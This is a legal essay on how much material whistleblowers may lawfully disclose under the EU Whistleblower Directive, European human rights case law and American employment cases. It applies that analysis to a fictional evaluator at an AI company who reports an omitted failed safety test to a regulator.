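# How much sensitive technical material a whistleblower may disclose, and how much a regulator needs

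## What is a minimum-necessary disclosure standard?

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger learned about through work to their employer, an authority or the public. Many countries forbid employers to punish people for such reports, and some also shield whistleblowers from lawsuits. These protections do not always cover everything the person discloses. A minimum-necessary standard is any rule that limits protection to the least information needed for the report's purpose. Under this standard, an accountant who reports a false invoice has a strong claim to protection for sending the invoice and a weaker one for sending the whole ledger.

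American health-privacy rules made the phrase "minimum necessary" familiar. In whistleblower law, the standard is mainly a necessity test, which protects a disclosure only if it was necessary to reveal the wrongdoing, or the whistleblower reasonably believed it was. For example, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the main European law on whistleblowing, frees people from liability for a report if they had reasonable grounds to believe that reporting the information "was necessary for revealing a breach".

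A test of actual need and a test of reasonable belief can lead to different results. Suppose an employee sends an authority ten documents, and an investigator later finds that three would have been enough. A test of actual need leaves the other seven unprotected, while a test of reasonable belief may protect all ten if a sensible person in the employee's position would have thought the authority needed them.

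### Four questions about any disclosure

Whether the law protects a disclosure depends on what the information concerns, how the whistleblower acquired it, how much they passed on, and to whom. A strength on one of these points does not make up for a weakness on another.

Scholars tend to define whistleblowing broadly. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a standard academic definition that includes immoral and illegitimate practices as well as illegal ones. Statutes are often narrower. The EU directive covers breaches of Union law in listed fields, including product safety, nuclear safety and data protection, though it also covers reasonable suspicions and breaches that are very likely to occur. California's general whistleblower statute protects workers who report violations of a law or regulation. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower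 legislation* gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that the model can give a would-be bioweapon maker very effective help. If no law forbids the release, the general statute does not protect an employee who reports it. California's SB 53, an AI-specific law that the governor signed in September 2025, partly closes this gap.

Acquisition means obtaining or copying the information, and the law treats it separately from passing the information on. Under the EU directive, a whistleblower is not liable for acquiring or accessing the reported information unless doing so was a criminal offense in its own right. An engineer who opens a file her job entitles her to read is therefore in a different position from one who breaks into a colleague's account, even if both send a regulator the same page.

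The minimum-necessary standard concerns how much material a whistleblower may disclose. This question has had less attention in AI policy than other questions about whistleblowing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report requested by California's governor, sets out the main choices for a legislature: whom to protect, which topics to cover and which reporting channels to require. It treats trade secrets and security as interests that a clear reporting process can help to manage, and it proposes no limit on the amount of material disclosed.

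The EU directive allows whistleblowers to report to their employer or directly to a competent authority. It protects public disclosure under narrower conditions, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or there are reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent. Authorities that receive trade secrets under the directive may not use or disclose them beyond what proper follow-up requires, so giving them a detailed file does less damage than publishing it online.

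A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how little anyone can conclude when some of these facts are missing. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as if the company was firing whistleblowers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the dismissals as evidence of the risks of self-regulation; Koch helps AI whistleblowers and writes as an advocate. OpenAI did not identify the information or the organization, so outsiders cannot tell whether the material concerned a danger or whether the researchers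 shared more than they needed to.

### Protection from retaliation and immunity from suit

Protection against retaliation limits what employers may do to people who report. The EU directive requires member states to prohibit dismissal, demotion, bad references, blacklisting and similar measures. LawAI explains that a worker in the United States who suffers retaliation can typically sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or get the job back.

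Immunity removes legal liability for the disclosure itself, which matters when a company sues over a disclosed trade secret or a prosecutor brings charges. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and whose holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from civil and criminal trade secret liability if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

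European law protects whistleblowers from both legal claims and retaliation in one instrument, while American law often separates the two protections. Katyal notes that the federal trade secret provision gives whistleblowers only immunity, so an employee who relies on it alone might defeat a trade secret claim and still lose her job. Winning a job back under a retaliation statute might not prevent a claim for breach of contract, since technology companies commonly require broad confidentiality agreements. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI at one time also tied departing employees' equity to a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce confidentiality agreements against whistleblowers, but few employees can predict whether a court will do so in their case.

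A company can sue a whistleblower for taking more material than her report needed. It can also accept that the report was lawful but say that it dismissed her for taking too much. The EU directive makes that defense harder because, once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and suffered a detriment, the employer must prove that it had duly justified grounds.

### What an AI developer has to lose

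An AI artifact is a technical record or product of AI development. The damage from a copy depends greatly on which artifact it is.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can usually run the model without the developer's monitoring, and the developer has no reliable way to get every copy back. Internal versions can be more dangerous than public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that AI companies often do research with "helpful-only" models, which they build to comply with any request. Someone who stole the weights of such a model would not have to get around any refusals.

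Code and training logs are mainly of commercial value. Katyal describes trade secrecy as the default way to protect algorithms and source code, because patents and copyright protect them poorly. This protection is fragile, since information that becomes generally known loses it. Training logs record the settings and progress of a training run, including failed attempts, and could save a competitor much of the cost of finding out what works.

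An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Even a table of pass rates that may look harmless can show an attacker which safeguards are weak. Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to publish evaluation information "with care taken to minimize information hazards" and to protect commercially sensitive material. If leaked test questions end up in training data, later models may also pass the test without being any safer.

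Transcripts record what testers asked and what the model answered. When a model fails a test on weapons or hacking, the transcript may contain hazardous detail, meaning information that would help someone cause harm, such as a working exploit or a dangerous protocol. The passage that best proves the failure may therefore also be the most dangerous to copy.

User records include conversations and account data. The harm from disclosing them falls on people who had no part in the wrongdoing and no say in the disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues argue that most of the information the public needs about AI models raises no privacy problem, with exceptions for internal training data and detailed usage data.

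### Why developers and regulators want different things from insiders

Developers have to plan for theft by their own staff. Bommasani and colleagues call model weights "high-value assets" and list insider threat detection and access controls among the practices that protect them. If an access log shows that an employee downloaded a large file, the developer can't tell from the log whether she means to sell it or to report a crime. LawAI argues that if the law protected every employee disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's weights and algorithmic secrets by hiring someone with access to them.

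This is a strong argument against unlimited protection, but a weaker one for limiting how much material a whistleblower may disclose, because a legislature could instead limit who may receive it. LawAI itself suggests that lawmakers worried about trade secrets could protect only reports to a designated government office that can handle the information securely. A copy can still leak on its way to the office or after it arrives.

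Kwon and Casper examined AI rules in the European Union, California and New York, along with a federal bill, and found that officials have no independent way to learn which systems a company runs internally or what those systems can do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither law requires developers to submit the underlying evaluation data or gives officials a way to check the summaries. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would still have to know which company to ask.

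An insider may need to give an investigator only a pointer, such as a file name, run number, date or witness, that shows where the evidence is without containing it. The European Union relied on similar reasoning when it adopted its whistleblower directive. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has gone further and asked AI workers to file confidential complaints through a secure portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

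Evidence from other industries gives limited support to the view that insiders matter. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 notable whistleblowers in cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% worked for the organization they reported, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. The sample is small and drawn from lists of well-known cases in which the whistleblower succeeded, so it cannot show how often insiders stay silent or how often regulators find the problem by themselves. Katyal cites figures that allow some comparison, with employee tips accounting for nearly 40% of initial fraud detections, internal audits for 16.5%, and management review for 13.4%. Those figures concern fraud, where investigators already know what kinds of records to look for.

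The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Katyal also discusses, suggests why an insider might want to send more than a tip. The company programmed its diesel cars to perform differently during regulators' tests than on the road, and the software was proprietary. An engineer could have told regulators where to look, and with the code, they could have seen how the deception worked. Katyal argues that employees should feel able to give source code to a lawyer or a federal official, but she accepts that code often reveals little until someone runs it with real data. That could be a reason to send the data too, or to send neither and let the regulator demand access to a working system.

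### The evaluator's choice

Consider a fictional evaluator at an AI company. She tests whether its newest model refuses to help users build weapons, and in one test the model fails. Later she reads the risk report that the company sent to its regulator and finds that it leaves out the failed test. She decides to tell the regulator, and she could send any of four packages:

1. a written account with pointers, such as the run number, the date, the name of the results file and the colleagues who saw it
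2. that account with summaries of the results and short extracts from the records
3. the full transcripts and the test code
4. the model weights.

The written account would expose few secrets, but the regulator would have only her word until it obtained the records, and the company might deny the story or delete the file. Summaries and extracts would let an official compare the results with the company's report. With the transcripts and code, a specialist could check whether the model failed or the test was faulty, though the transcripts might contain instructions for building a weapon. The weights would let the regulator repeat the test if it had the staff and hardware to run the model, but the whole model would be exposed if the copy leaked.

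How much she needs to send depends partly on what she is reporting. If she is reporting that the company left out a test result, she has to show that the test took place, that the model failed it and that the result was omitted. If she is reporting that the model itself is dangerous, the regulator may need to examine the failure in detail. How she gets the material also matters. She may use the transcripts every day in her job, while copying the weights could require her to get around the company's access controls. If she sent the transcripts to a journalist instead of the regulator, the weapon instructions would reach someone who may have no legal duty to keep them secret.

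## What must be necessary under the EU Whistleblower Directive?

The necessity test in Article 21 of the European Union's whistleblower directive applies to the disclosure. Separate rules cover how the whistleblower acquired the information and whether her employer may punish her. Because a directive binds governments, each member state has to write these rules into its own law.

### Qualifying for protection

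A whistleblower must meet two conditions in Article 6 before the question of necessity comes up. When she made the report, she must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within the directive's scope. She must also have reported through her employer's channel, to a competent authority or, in limited circumstances, to the public.

She does not need proof, since reasonable suspicions are enough, but recital 43 excludes unsubstantiated rumours and information that is already fully public. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they cannot override them.)

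Neither condition limits how much an employee may send, so one who attaches twenty unneeded files to an honest report still qualifies for protection against retaliation. The extra files may nevertheless expose her to a lawsuit, or to a dismissal that her employer would have to justify.

### Disclosure

Under Article 21(2), a whistleblower who passes the necessity test has not broken any restriction on disclosure and incurs no liability "of any kind" for her report. An employer cannot remove this protection with a confidentiality agreement, because Article 24 prevents contracts from limiting rights under the directive.

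The test is whether the whistleblower believed the disclosure was necessary and had reasonable grounds for believing it. Article 21(2) uses the past tense, requiring that she "had reasonable grounds" for thinking so. Article 6, which covers her belief that the information was true, adds "at the time of reporting". Article 21(2) has no such phrase, but it would make little sense to judge her decision by facts that came to light afterwards. Her disclosure does not become unnecessary because an investigator later finds a confession in a file she never saw.

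Article 21 makes reasonable belief that the disclosure was necessary the test for lawsuits, including those over trade secrets. Companies can argue for a stricter test because Recitals 97 and 98, on lawsuits and trade secrets, refer to disclosures that were necessary and do not mention belief. That argument is weak, since Article 21 covers both subjects.

Recital 91 states that protection "should not extend to superfluous information" that a person revealed without reasonable grounds for thinking it necessary. This wording suggests that a court should consider the superfluous information separately from the rest of the disclosure. If an engineer reports a brake defect and attaches a list of her colleagues' salaries, she may be liable for disclosing the salaries, but she keeps her protection for the report on the brakes.

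How much a whistleblower may send depends heavily on the meaning of "revealing", which the directive does not define. On a narrow reading, she has revealed a breach once the authority knows what happened and where to look. Most documents would then be unnecessary, because telling the authority where to look would often be enough. On a wider reading, she may also give the authority what it needs to check the allegation.

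The wider reading fits the rest of the directive better. Recital 92 protects people who copy documents or take them off the premises, which would be odd if handing the copies over were normally unnecessary. Article 15 also recognises that someone may conceal or destroy the evidence. An employer could reply that the whistleblower could begin with a short report, because the authority's staff have to stay in contact with her and ask for more information where necessary. That reply is less convincing if she expects to lose access to the files as soon as the company learns of the investigation.

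### Acquisition

Article 21(3) exempts whistleblowers from liability for acquiring information, and the examples in recital 92 are generous to employees. They may copy documents they are allowed to read, or remove them from the building, even if their contracts make the documents company property. The exemption can also cover someone who read a co-worker's emails or opened files she does not normally use in her work. It does not cover a "self-standing criminal offence" such as physical trespass or hacking, which remains subject to national criminal law.

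How much the exemption protects a whistleblower therefore depends on national criminal law. In the case discussed below, Luxembourg's courts convicted two former employees of an accounting firm of theft for taking client files. Where the law treats copying an employer's files as theft, a prosecutor could argue that the exemption does not apply. Recital 92 supports the opposite reading, at least for people who had lawful access to the files, but a recital is a weaker defense than an article.

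The exemption also covers only information that the whistleblower goes on to report or publish. Someone who copies a whole folder and sends an authority five pages cannot rely on the wording of Article 21(3) for the rest. Sending the whole folder would bring all of it within Article 21(3), but could fail the necessity test in Article 21(2). The safest course is to copy only what will be disclosed, which may be difficult for an employee who has only a few minutes with the files. Under Article 21(4), ordinary law governs liability for acts that were not necessary to reveal the breach. Under recital 92, national courts judging such acts should consider all the circumstances, including proportionality.

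An employee who commits a crime to get information does not lose the directive's protection for reporting it. She could be convicted of hacking and still use the directive to defend herself if the company sued her over the report.

### Lawsuits and excluded material

Article 21(7) applies the reasonable-belief test to lawsuits. If a company sues a whistleblower for defamation, disclosure of trade secrets, or breach of copyright, secrecy or data protection rules, she can ask the court to dismiss the case because of her report. Under recital 97, the company has to prove that she did not meet the directive's conditions. If she met them, her disclosure of a trade secret also counts as lawful under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive.

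The exemption does not cover some material, whatever the whistleblower believed. The directive does not affect national or EU rules on classified information, legal and medical privilege, the secrecy of judges' deliberations or criminal procedure. A letter from a company's outside lawyers could therefore fall outside the exemption even if it contains a clear admission of wrongdoing. But under recital 27, people with other professional duties of secrecy, such as accountants, can qualify for protection if disclosing confidential client information is necessary to reveal a breach.

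### Going public

Article 15 protects a public disclosure in three situations:

- The whistleblower first reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally beforehand, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The limit is normally three months, and authorities can take six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
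- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because the authority is itself involved in the breach.

Article 15 does not apply to disclosures made directly to journalists under a country's own press-freedom rules, if it has them.

The necessity test also applies to publication. Sending a file to a regulator may meet the test even if posting the same file online would not, because a regulator may need a complete test record to check an allegation that newspaper readers could understand from a summary.

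### National laws and the Commission's evaluation

Article 25 allows member states to give whistleblowers more protection than the directive requires. A country could therefore drop the necessity test. A law that protected only disclosures that turned out to be necessary would give less protection than Article 21(2) requires.

Member states had until December 2021 to pass laws implementing the directive. All had passed one by June 2024, according to EPRS (2024), the European Parliament's research service. The laws vary in quality. The EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) rates none of the 27 countries as fully compliant. Government Accountability Project's *New Report Finds EU’s Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* (2026) announced a country-by-country study with a similar conclusion. Both sources come from the whistleblower-protection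 movement, but the European Commission has also found fault with the national laws. Its July 2024 report listed the exemptions from liability among the areas that needed improvement, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra.

The necessity test is part of those exemptions, so an employee who relies on the directive's wording may find that her national law protects her less. She also cannot count on the European Commission to correct this soon. The Commission took many governments to court for adopting their laws late, but according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, as of April 2026 it had not acted against any over the content of those laws. The monitor also records concern about a German ruling that limited protection for external reports.

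The Commission is evaluating the directive but missed the 17 December 2025 deadline that Article 27 set for its report. Nowers and Terracol (2026), in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, report that the Commission began the process in August 2025 and collected answers to its questionnaire until 22 April 2026. They warn of an "ugly risk of revision", since reopening the directive could also weaken it.

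The Commission asked the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body that represents employers, workers and civil society, to contribute. The technical annex to the EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* describes consultations with 84 organisations, most of them during visits to Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania in early 2026. The committee adopted its opinion in June. The EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* summarises its conclusion that the national laws were generally an important step forward but that major gaps remained in practice. Many of the people the committee consulted thought the directive should cover more subjects, especially workplace issues.

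### The human rights criteria

Whistleblowers in Europe can also rely on freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court, applies the Convention. Its judgments also matter for the directive, which draws on them according to recital 31.

The court set out its approach in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), a case about a public official who disclosed confidential information from his workplace. It examines six criteria:

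- whether the person could have used another channel, such as a superior or an authority
- the public interest in the information
- whether the information was authentic
- the damage to the employer
- whether the person acted in good faith
- how severe the punishment was.

The number of documents is not one of the six factors. A large disclosure can do more damage than a small one, but it can also be of greater public interest, so volume can count for or against the whistleblower.

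In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears the court's most important cases, refined the criteria from *Guja*. The judges confirmed that employees should normally report inside the organisation first, but accepted that they may go directly to outsiders when the problem is the employer's normal and lawful business. They held that the public interest is strongest when the information concerns unlawful acts, weaker for lawful but reprehensible conduct, and weakest for matters that merely provoke public controversy. Courts must now also weigh all the harm that a disclosure causes, including harm to customers and to the public interest in professional secrecy, whereas *Guja* mentioned only harm to the employer.

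The authenticity criterion gives whistleblowers a reason to collect evidence. They must check their information as far as they can, though it does not have to be right. In an earlier case the court refused to find good faith in someone who relied on a rumour and had no evidence. The EU directive does not protect people who report rumours either, so taking too little material may be as risky for an employee as taking too much.

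### Deltour's 45,000 pages and Halet's 16 documents

Antoine Deltour and Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which obtained tax rulings for multinational companies. In these rulings, the tax authorities agreed how they would tax a company's future operations.

Deltour, whom the judgment calls A.D., was an auditor. On 13 October 2010, the day before he left the firm, he copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents. About 20,000 of those pages were tax documents, in 538 folders of rulings. He gave the tax documents to a journalist the following summer, and French television broadcast a program about them in May 2012. Halet saw the program, contacted the same journalist, and late that year gave him 16 documents (14 tax returns and two covering letters). A consortium of journalists put both sets online in November 2014, and the affair became known as LuxLeaks.

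A Luxembourg court convicted both men of theft, breach of professional secrecy and other offenses in 2016. The next year, the Court of Appeal accepted Deltour's defense that he was a whistleblower when he handed over the rulings, because they had started a European debate about corporate taxation. It rejected the same defense for Halet, although he had taken far fewer documents, and fined him €1,000. In its view, his documents contained nothing "essential, new and previously unknown", so the damage to PwC outweighed their value. The prosecution had contrasted Halet's 16 documents with Deltour's more than 500, but still argued that the balance went against Halet.

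Deltour at first remained convicted of taking the documents, because he had not yet decided to publish them when he copied them. For that he received a six-month suspended prison sentence and a €1,500 fine, a heavier penalty than Halet's. Luxembourg's highest court overturned that part of the judgment in January 2018. It reasoned that protecting the disclosure would mean little if the state could punish him for acquiring the documents. Deltour was then acquitted of every charge concerning the tax documents. His conviction for taking PwC's internal training materials stood, but the court did not impose a sentence.

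Halet won his case at the European Court of Human Rights by twelve votes to five. The court rejected the idea that a disclosure must contain essential new information. The judges reasoned that public debates continue and that people sometimes have to raise an alarm more than once before anyone acts. The tax returns also added to Deltour's documents because any taxpayer could understand a tax return, particularly one from a famous company, while few members of the public could follow a complex ruling. The judges weighed these benefits against the theft of data, the breach of professional secrecy, and the harm to PwC and its clients. They found no evidence of lasting damage to PwC and concluded that the public interest outweighed all the harm.

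In both men's cases, the courts looked at what the documents contributed, and the number of documents did not settle the outcome. Deltour's hundreds of rulings showed how widespread the practice was, which a handful might not have done. The Luxembourg courts counted it against Halet that his few documents repeated what people already knew, but the Strasbourg court disagreed about their value. The conviction over the training materials suggests that an employee needs a reason for each kind of document he takes. This is weak evidence, however, because the court left that conviction in place on the ground that the earlier judgment on it had become final.

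*Halet* does not show how a court would apply the EU directive, because the human rights judges weighed public benefit against harm, while Article 21(2) requires the whistleblower to have reasonably thought the disclosure necessary to reveal a breach. Halet might have found necessity harder to show, since PwC's tax practices were lawful in Luxembourg and the first program had already exposed them. He would also have had to satisfy Article 15, because he went to a journalist without first reporting to an authority. The judgment helps whistleblowers mainly by rejecting the argument that documents are worthless if they only confirm or illustrate what the public has already heard.

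Four of the five dissenting judges objected that the refined criteria were too vague, especially the protection for information that merely provokes debate. They thought neither employees nor prosecutors could predict the outcome of a case. Their objection has some force, since Halet waited more than ten years after his disclosure to learn that the law protected him.

### The evaluator's four packages

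Suppose the fictional AI evaluator works in the EU and that leaving the failed test out of the risk report breaches a law within the directive's scope. Her written account with pointers would easily pass the necessity test. So would the summaries and short extracts, because she has good reason to fear that the company will deny the test took place. The full transcripts and test code are less certain to pass. She could defend sending them if she reasonably believed that the regulator could not otherwise tell a real failure from a faulty test, but a transcript with weapon instructions may be superfluous if she is reporting only the omission. The model weights would probably fail, since she can show without them that the company hid a result. If she had to get around access controls to copy them, she might also have committed a self-standing criminal offense, and Article 21(3) would not protect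 her from prosecution for it.

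## When do courts protect an employee who takes documents?

Self-help is when an employee takes an employer's documents as evidence without going through a court or an authority. The EU directive has rules for it, but the American statutes in the leading cases do not mention documents. American judges have therefore had to decide when an employer may punish an employee for taking them, usually by weighing the facts of each case.

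Most of these cases concern discrimination at work, not safety. They also came before Congress created the federal trade secret immunity in 2016.

### Why judges weigh the facts

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main American law against job discrimination, forbids employers from punishing people for taking part in a discrimination case or for opposing discrimination in other ways. Courts protect opposition only if it is reasonable, so they must decide whether taking or passing on a document was a reasonable form of it.

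In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins. Co.* (2008), Judge Gilman explained for a federal appeals court why courts must balance the interests of employers and employees when an employee takes documents. Too much protection would lead some employees to steal confidential documents to use in a future dispute, but with too little, an employer could fire someone for complaining and cite the documents as its reason.

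Gilman drew on several earlier cases. An employee named O'Day searched his supervisor's desk on the night McDonnell Douglas denied him a promotion, photocopied a file marked personal and sensitive, and later showed it to a co-worker. An appeals court ruled for the company in 1996. Two years later, another appeals court revived the claim of a Monsanto manager named Kempcke, who had found documents on his work computer that seemed to show a plan to push out older managers. He had given them to his lawyer and refused to return them. The judges thought a jury could side with him because he had come across the documents innocently and had not misused them.

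An Ohio trial court was less forgiving in 2005. Watkins, a Ford employee, said he had found profiles of his colleagues in a book left in the open, that nobody had marked them confidential, and that he gave them only to his lawyer. The court held that he had breached his employer's trust and could have asked for the profiles through legal channels. By his own account, he had acted much as Kempcke did, so an employee who read both rulings would still have had trouble predicting how a court would treat her.

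### The factors in *Niswander* and *Quinlan*

Gilman listed six factors for deciding whether an employee acted reasonably in passing on confidential documents. The New Jersey Supreme Court expanded the list to seven in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp.* (2010), a case under the state's Law Against Discrimination. Both lists refer to discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand relevant documents from the other.

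| | *Niswander* (2008) | *Quinlan* (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | An insurance claims adjuster gave her lawyers emails about her work and claim files containing customers' personal information. | A human resources executive copied about 1,800 pages for her lawyers, and later her supervisor's performance appraisal. |
| Result | She lost. The court did not protect her delivery of the documents. | She won. The company could fire her for taking documents but not for using them in her lawsuit. |
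| Acquisition | Factor 1: how she obtained the documents | Factor 1: whether she came across them innocently, for example in her ordinary work |
| Recipients | Factor 2: to whom she gave them | Factor 2: what she did with them (sharing them with a lawyer helps her, and showing them to unauthorised colleagues hurts her) |
| Content | Factor 3: the need for confidentiality and the relevance to her claim | Factor 3: whether they contain legally privileged material, trade secrets or personal information |
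| Circumstances of the disclosure | Factor 4: why she handed them over, including whether she was answering a discovery request | Factor 5: their relevance, weighed against any disruption to the business |
| Employer's rules | Factor 5: the scope of the privacy policy | Factor 4: whether she broke a clear policy that the employer routinely enforced, or a general duty of loyalty |
| Alternatives | Factor 6: whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking the policy | Factor 6: why she copied the document instead of describing it to her lawyer, including any risk that the employer would discard or destroy it |
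| Purpose of the law | No separate factor | Factor 7: the aims of discrimination law and the effect on the balance between employers' and employees' rights |

Neither list includes the number of documents taken, but it can still matter indirectly, because an employee who takes more documents is likely to take more that are irrelevant or private.

Kathleen Niswander worked from home and had joined a class action over unequal pay. In September 2005 her lawyers asked for any documents that might be "even remotely helpful". She had nothing about pay, so she sent papers connected with what she saw as retaliation by her supervisor. Some were claim files that contained no evidence of retaliation and served only to jog her memory. The company received the papers through the lawsuit and fired her that December.

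The court thought she could have written notes instead. It gave her little credit for having lawful access to the files, because she had searched them for evidence rather than finding it by chance. But Gilman wrote that the analysis would have differed if the documents had reasonably supported the pay claim, or if she had reasonably believed they did. This is close to the test in Article 21(2) of the EU directive, although the judges reached it without a statute that mentions necessity.

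Niswander would probably have lost even if the company had been wrong to think she broke its policy. Under the court's earlier rulings, an employer that honestly believed an employee had broken its policy does not lose merely because it was mistaken. The EU directive is harder on employers, which must prove that they had duly justified grounds for their actions. Niswander lost her job but owed no damages, because the trial court dismissed the company's claim that she had wrongfully taken its property, and the company did not appeal.

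### Must an employee use the safer alternative?

Two judges in *Niswander* disagreed about the sixth factor. Judge McKeague thought an employee who could preserve the evidence without breaking company policy must do so, however strong the rest of her case. He also doubted that documents with no possible relevance could ever deserve protection. Judge Gilman replied that McKeague's approach would come close to a presumption against employees that another federal appeals court had rejected. He thought it might be reasonable, for example, for an employee who reasonably believes she is facing discrimination to take confidential documents to a lawyer for advice, even if she had another option.

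The court did not have to settle the question, but it matters a great deal for whistleblowers. McKeague's approach would turn the balancing test into a strict necessity test, because an employee can almost always write down what she saw instead of copying it. Notes are a poor substitute when the employer is likely to deny that the original exists. The sixth factor in *Quinlan*, which has courts consider whether the employer might have destroyed the document or someone might have questioned its authenticity, deals with this better.

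### Why Joyce Quinlan won

Quinlan was the executive director of human resources at Curtiss-Wright. In 2003 the company promoted Kenneth Lewis, a man with much less experience, to be her supervisor. Proskauer's *New Jersey Supreme Court leaves employers with little protection* (2010) recounts that she consulted lawyers and, without telling them, began copying files she had access to through her job. Many contained personal information about other employees. She copied 1,800 pages, and the company found out when her lawyers produced them in discovery.

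Several weeks later, in the course of her work, the chief executive gave her his appraisal of Lewis, which rated Lewis as needing improvement in several areas. She copied it for her lawyers, who questioned Lewis about it under oath before he had seen it. The company then fired her and said her taking of confidential information was theft.

The trial judge told the jury that Curtiss-Wright could fire her for taking the documents, including the appraisal, but not for her lawyers' use of them in the case. The jury found that the company had fired her for pursuing her claim. The timing may have helped her, since the company already knew about the 1,800 pages and fired her only after the appraisal came up in questioning.

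An appeals court overturned the verdict because it feared that employees would feel free to copy confidential files as long as they later used them in a lawsuit. The New Jersey Supreme Court restored the verdict by five votes to two. According to Whistleblower Network News' *New Jersey Supreme Court answers a document dilemma* (2010), the judgment was worth $10,649,117. The case later returned to the appeals court, which ruled again in April 2012.

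Although Quinlan won, the Supreme Court agreed with the trial judge that her copying of 1,800 pages was not protected. It did protect her use of the appraisal in her lawsuit, and it refused to let an employer defeat a retaliation claim simply by writing "theft" in a dismissal letter.

Justice Albin dissented. Greco's article for employers quotes his complaint that the majority had drawn a "hair-splitting distinction" and signalled that "employee theft may actually pay". The first criticism is convincing, at least from an employee's point of view. She has to take a document before she can use it, so a rule that protects only the use leaves her unprotected from the moment she copies it. Whether she keeps her job may then depend on what a jury believes about her employer's motives.

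Albin's second point is less certain. The majority answered that taking documents would remain risky for employees, because a jury might accept that the employer fired someone for the taking. The law firm Proskauer considered that answer unrealistic and warned that a company would run a high risk by firing an employee after her lawyers had used the documents. The firm had an interest in the outcome, since its lawyers had filed a brief for an association of New Jersey employers.

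### Copying whole folders

Mary Cafasso worked for General Dynamics C4 Systems, a defense contractor, and helped it comply with an agreement that gave the government rights in certain inventions. She suspected the company was hiding inventions from the government. According to the National Law Review (2011), she copied company files after learning she would lose her job but before she left. She then sued under the False Claims Act, which allows private individuals to bring fraud cases on the government's behalf, and the company countersued her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

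Cafasso had copied nearly eleven gigabytes of data, or tens of thousands of pages. According to the court in *US ex rel Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), she chose files by browsing folders and reading file names, without opening any documents. If something looked relevant, she testified, "I just grabbed the whole folder". The folders contained confidential legal advice, trade secrets belonging to her employer and other contractors, sensitive government information, and at least one patent application under a government secrecy order.

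Cafasso asked the court to recognise an exception to confidentiality agreements for people who disclose information to support a fraud case. The judges saw "some merit" in the idea but did not decide whether to adopt it. They wrote that even with such an exception, an employee would have to show why removing the documents was "reasonably necessary" to pursue the claim, and that Cafasso had not done so for any particular document. The court also held that her contact with government investigators did not excuse taking so much.

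Because the court left the exception open, the ruling is weaker authority than its language suggests. It doesn't settle whether an employee who took twenty carefully chosen files would win, or whether one who took eleven gigabytes must always lose. It does suggest that an employee should prepare her defense by having a reason for each document she takes. The hundreds of tax rulings Antoine Deltour took showed how widespread a practice was, but Cafasso offered no comparable explanation for the volume she took.

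Her fraud case was also dismissed, because her complaint did not identify a single false claim for payment, although she had the eleven gigabytes and had had access to the company's records. When the company first asked the trial court to dismiss the case, the court suggested that she amend her complaint, and she submitted a 733-page version. The judges refused to allow it, partly because the company would have had to search through all of it to respond. A regulator with a small staff could have the same trouble with a huge, unsorted disclosure.

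### Criminal charges

An employee can also face prosecution for taking documents. Ivonne Saavedra was a clerk for the school board in North Bergen, New Jersey, supporting a team that assessed children with learning disabilities. In 2009 she and her son sued the board, alleging discrimination and retaliation for complaints about pay, working conditions and other matters. Her lawyer later gave the board several hundred of its own documents in discovery, and the board reported her to the county prosecutor.

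Prosecutors alleged that she had taken 367 confidential student records. The records included a parent's bank statement and a psychiatrist's appointment schedule that named the children he was treating. She had allegedly taken the originals of 69 records, so the board no longer had them in its files. A grand jury indicted her for theft and official misconduct, and she argued that *Quinlan* gave her a right to take documents for a discrimination case.

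The New Jersey Supreme Court disagreed in *State v. Ivonne Saavedra* (2015). Justice Patterson wrote for the majority that *Quinlan* concerned retaliation by employers and had nothing to do with criminal law. The indictment could stand, although Saavedra could still argue at trial that she honestly believed she had a right to take the records. If she made that argument, the jury could consider many of the factors from *Quinlan*, including what was in the documents and why she had not asked for them in discovery.

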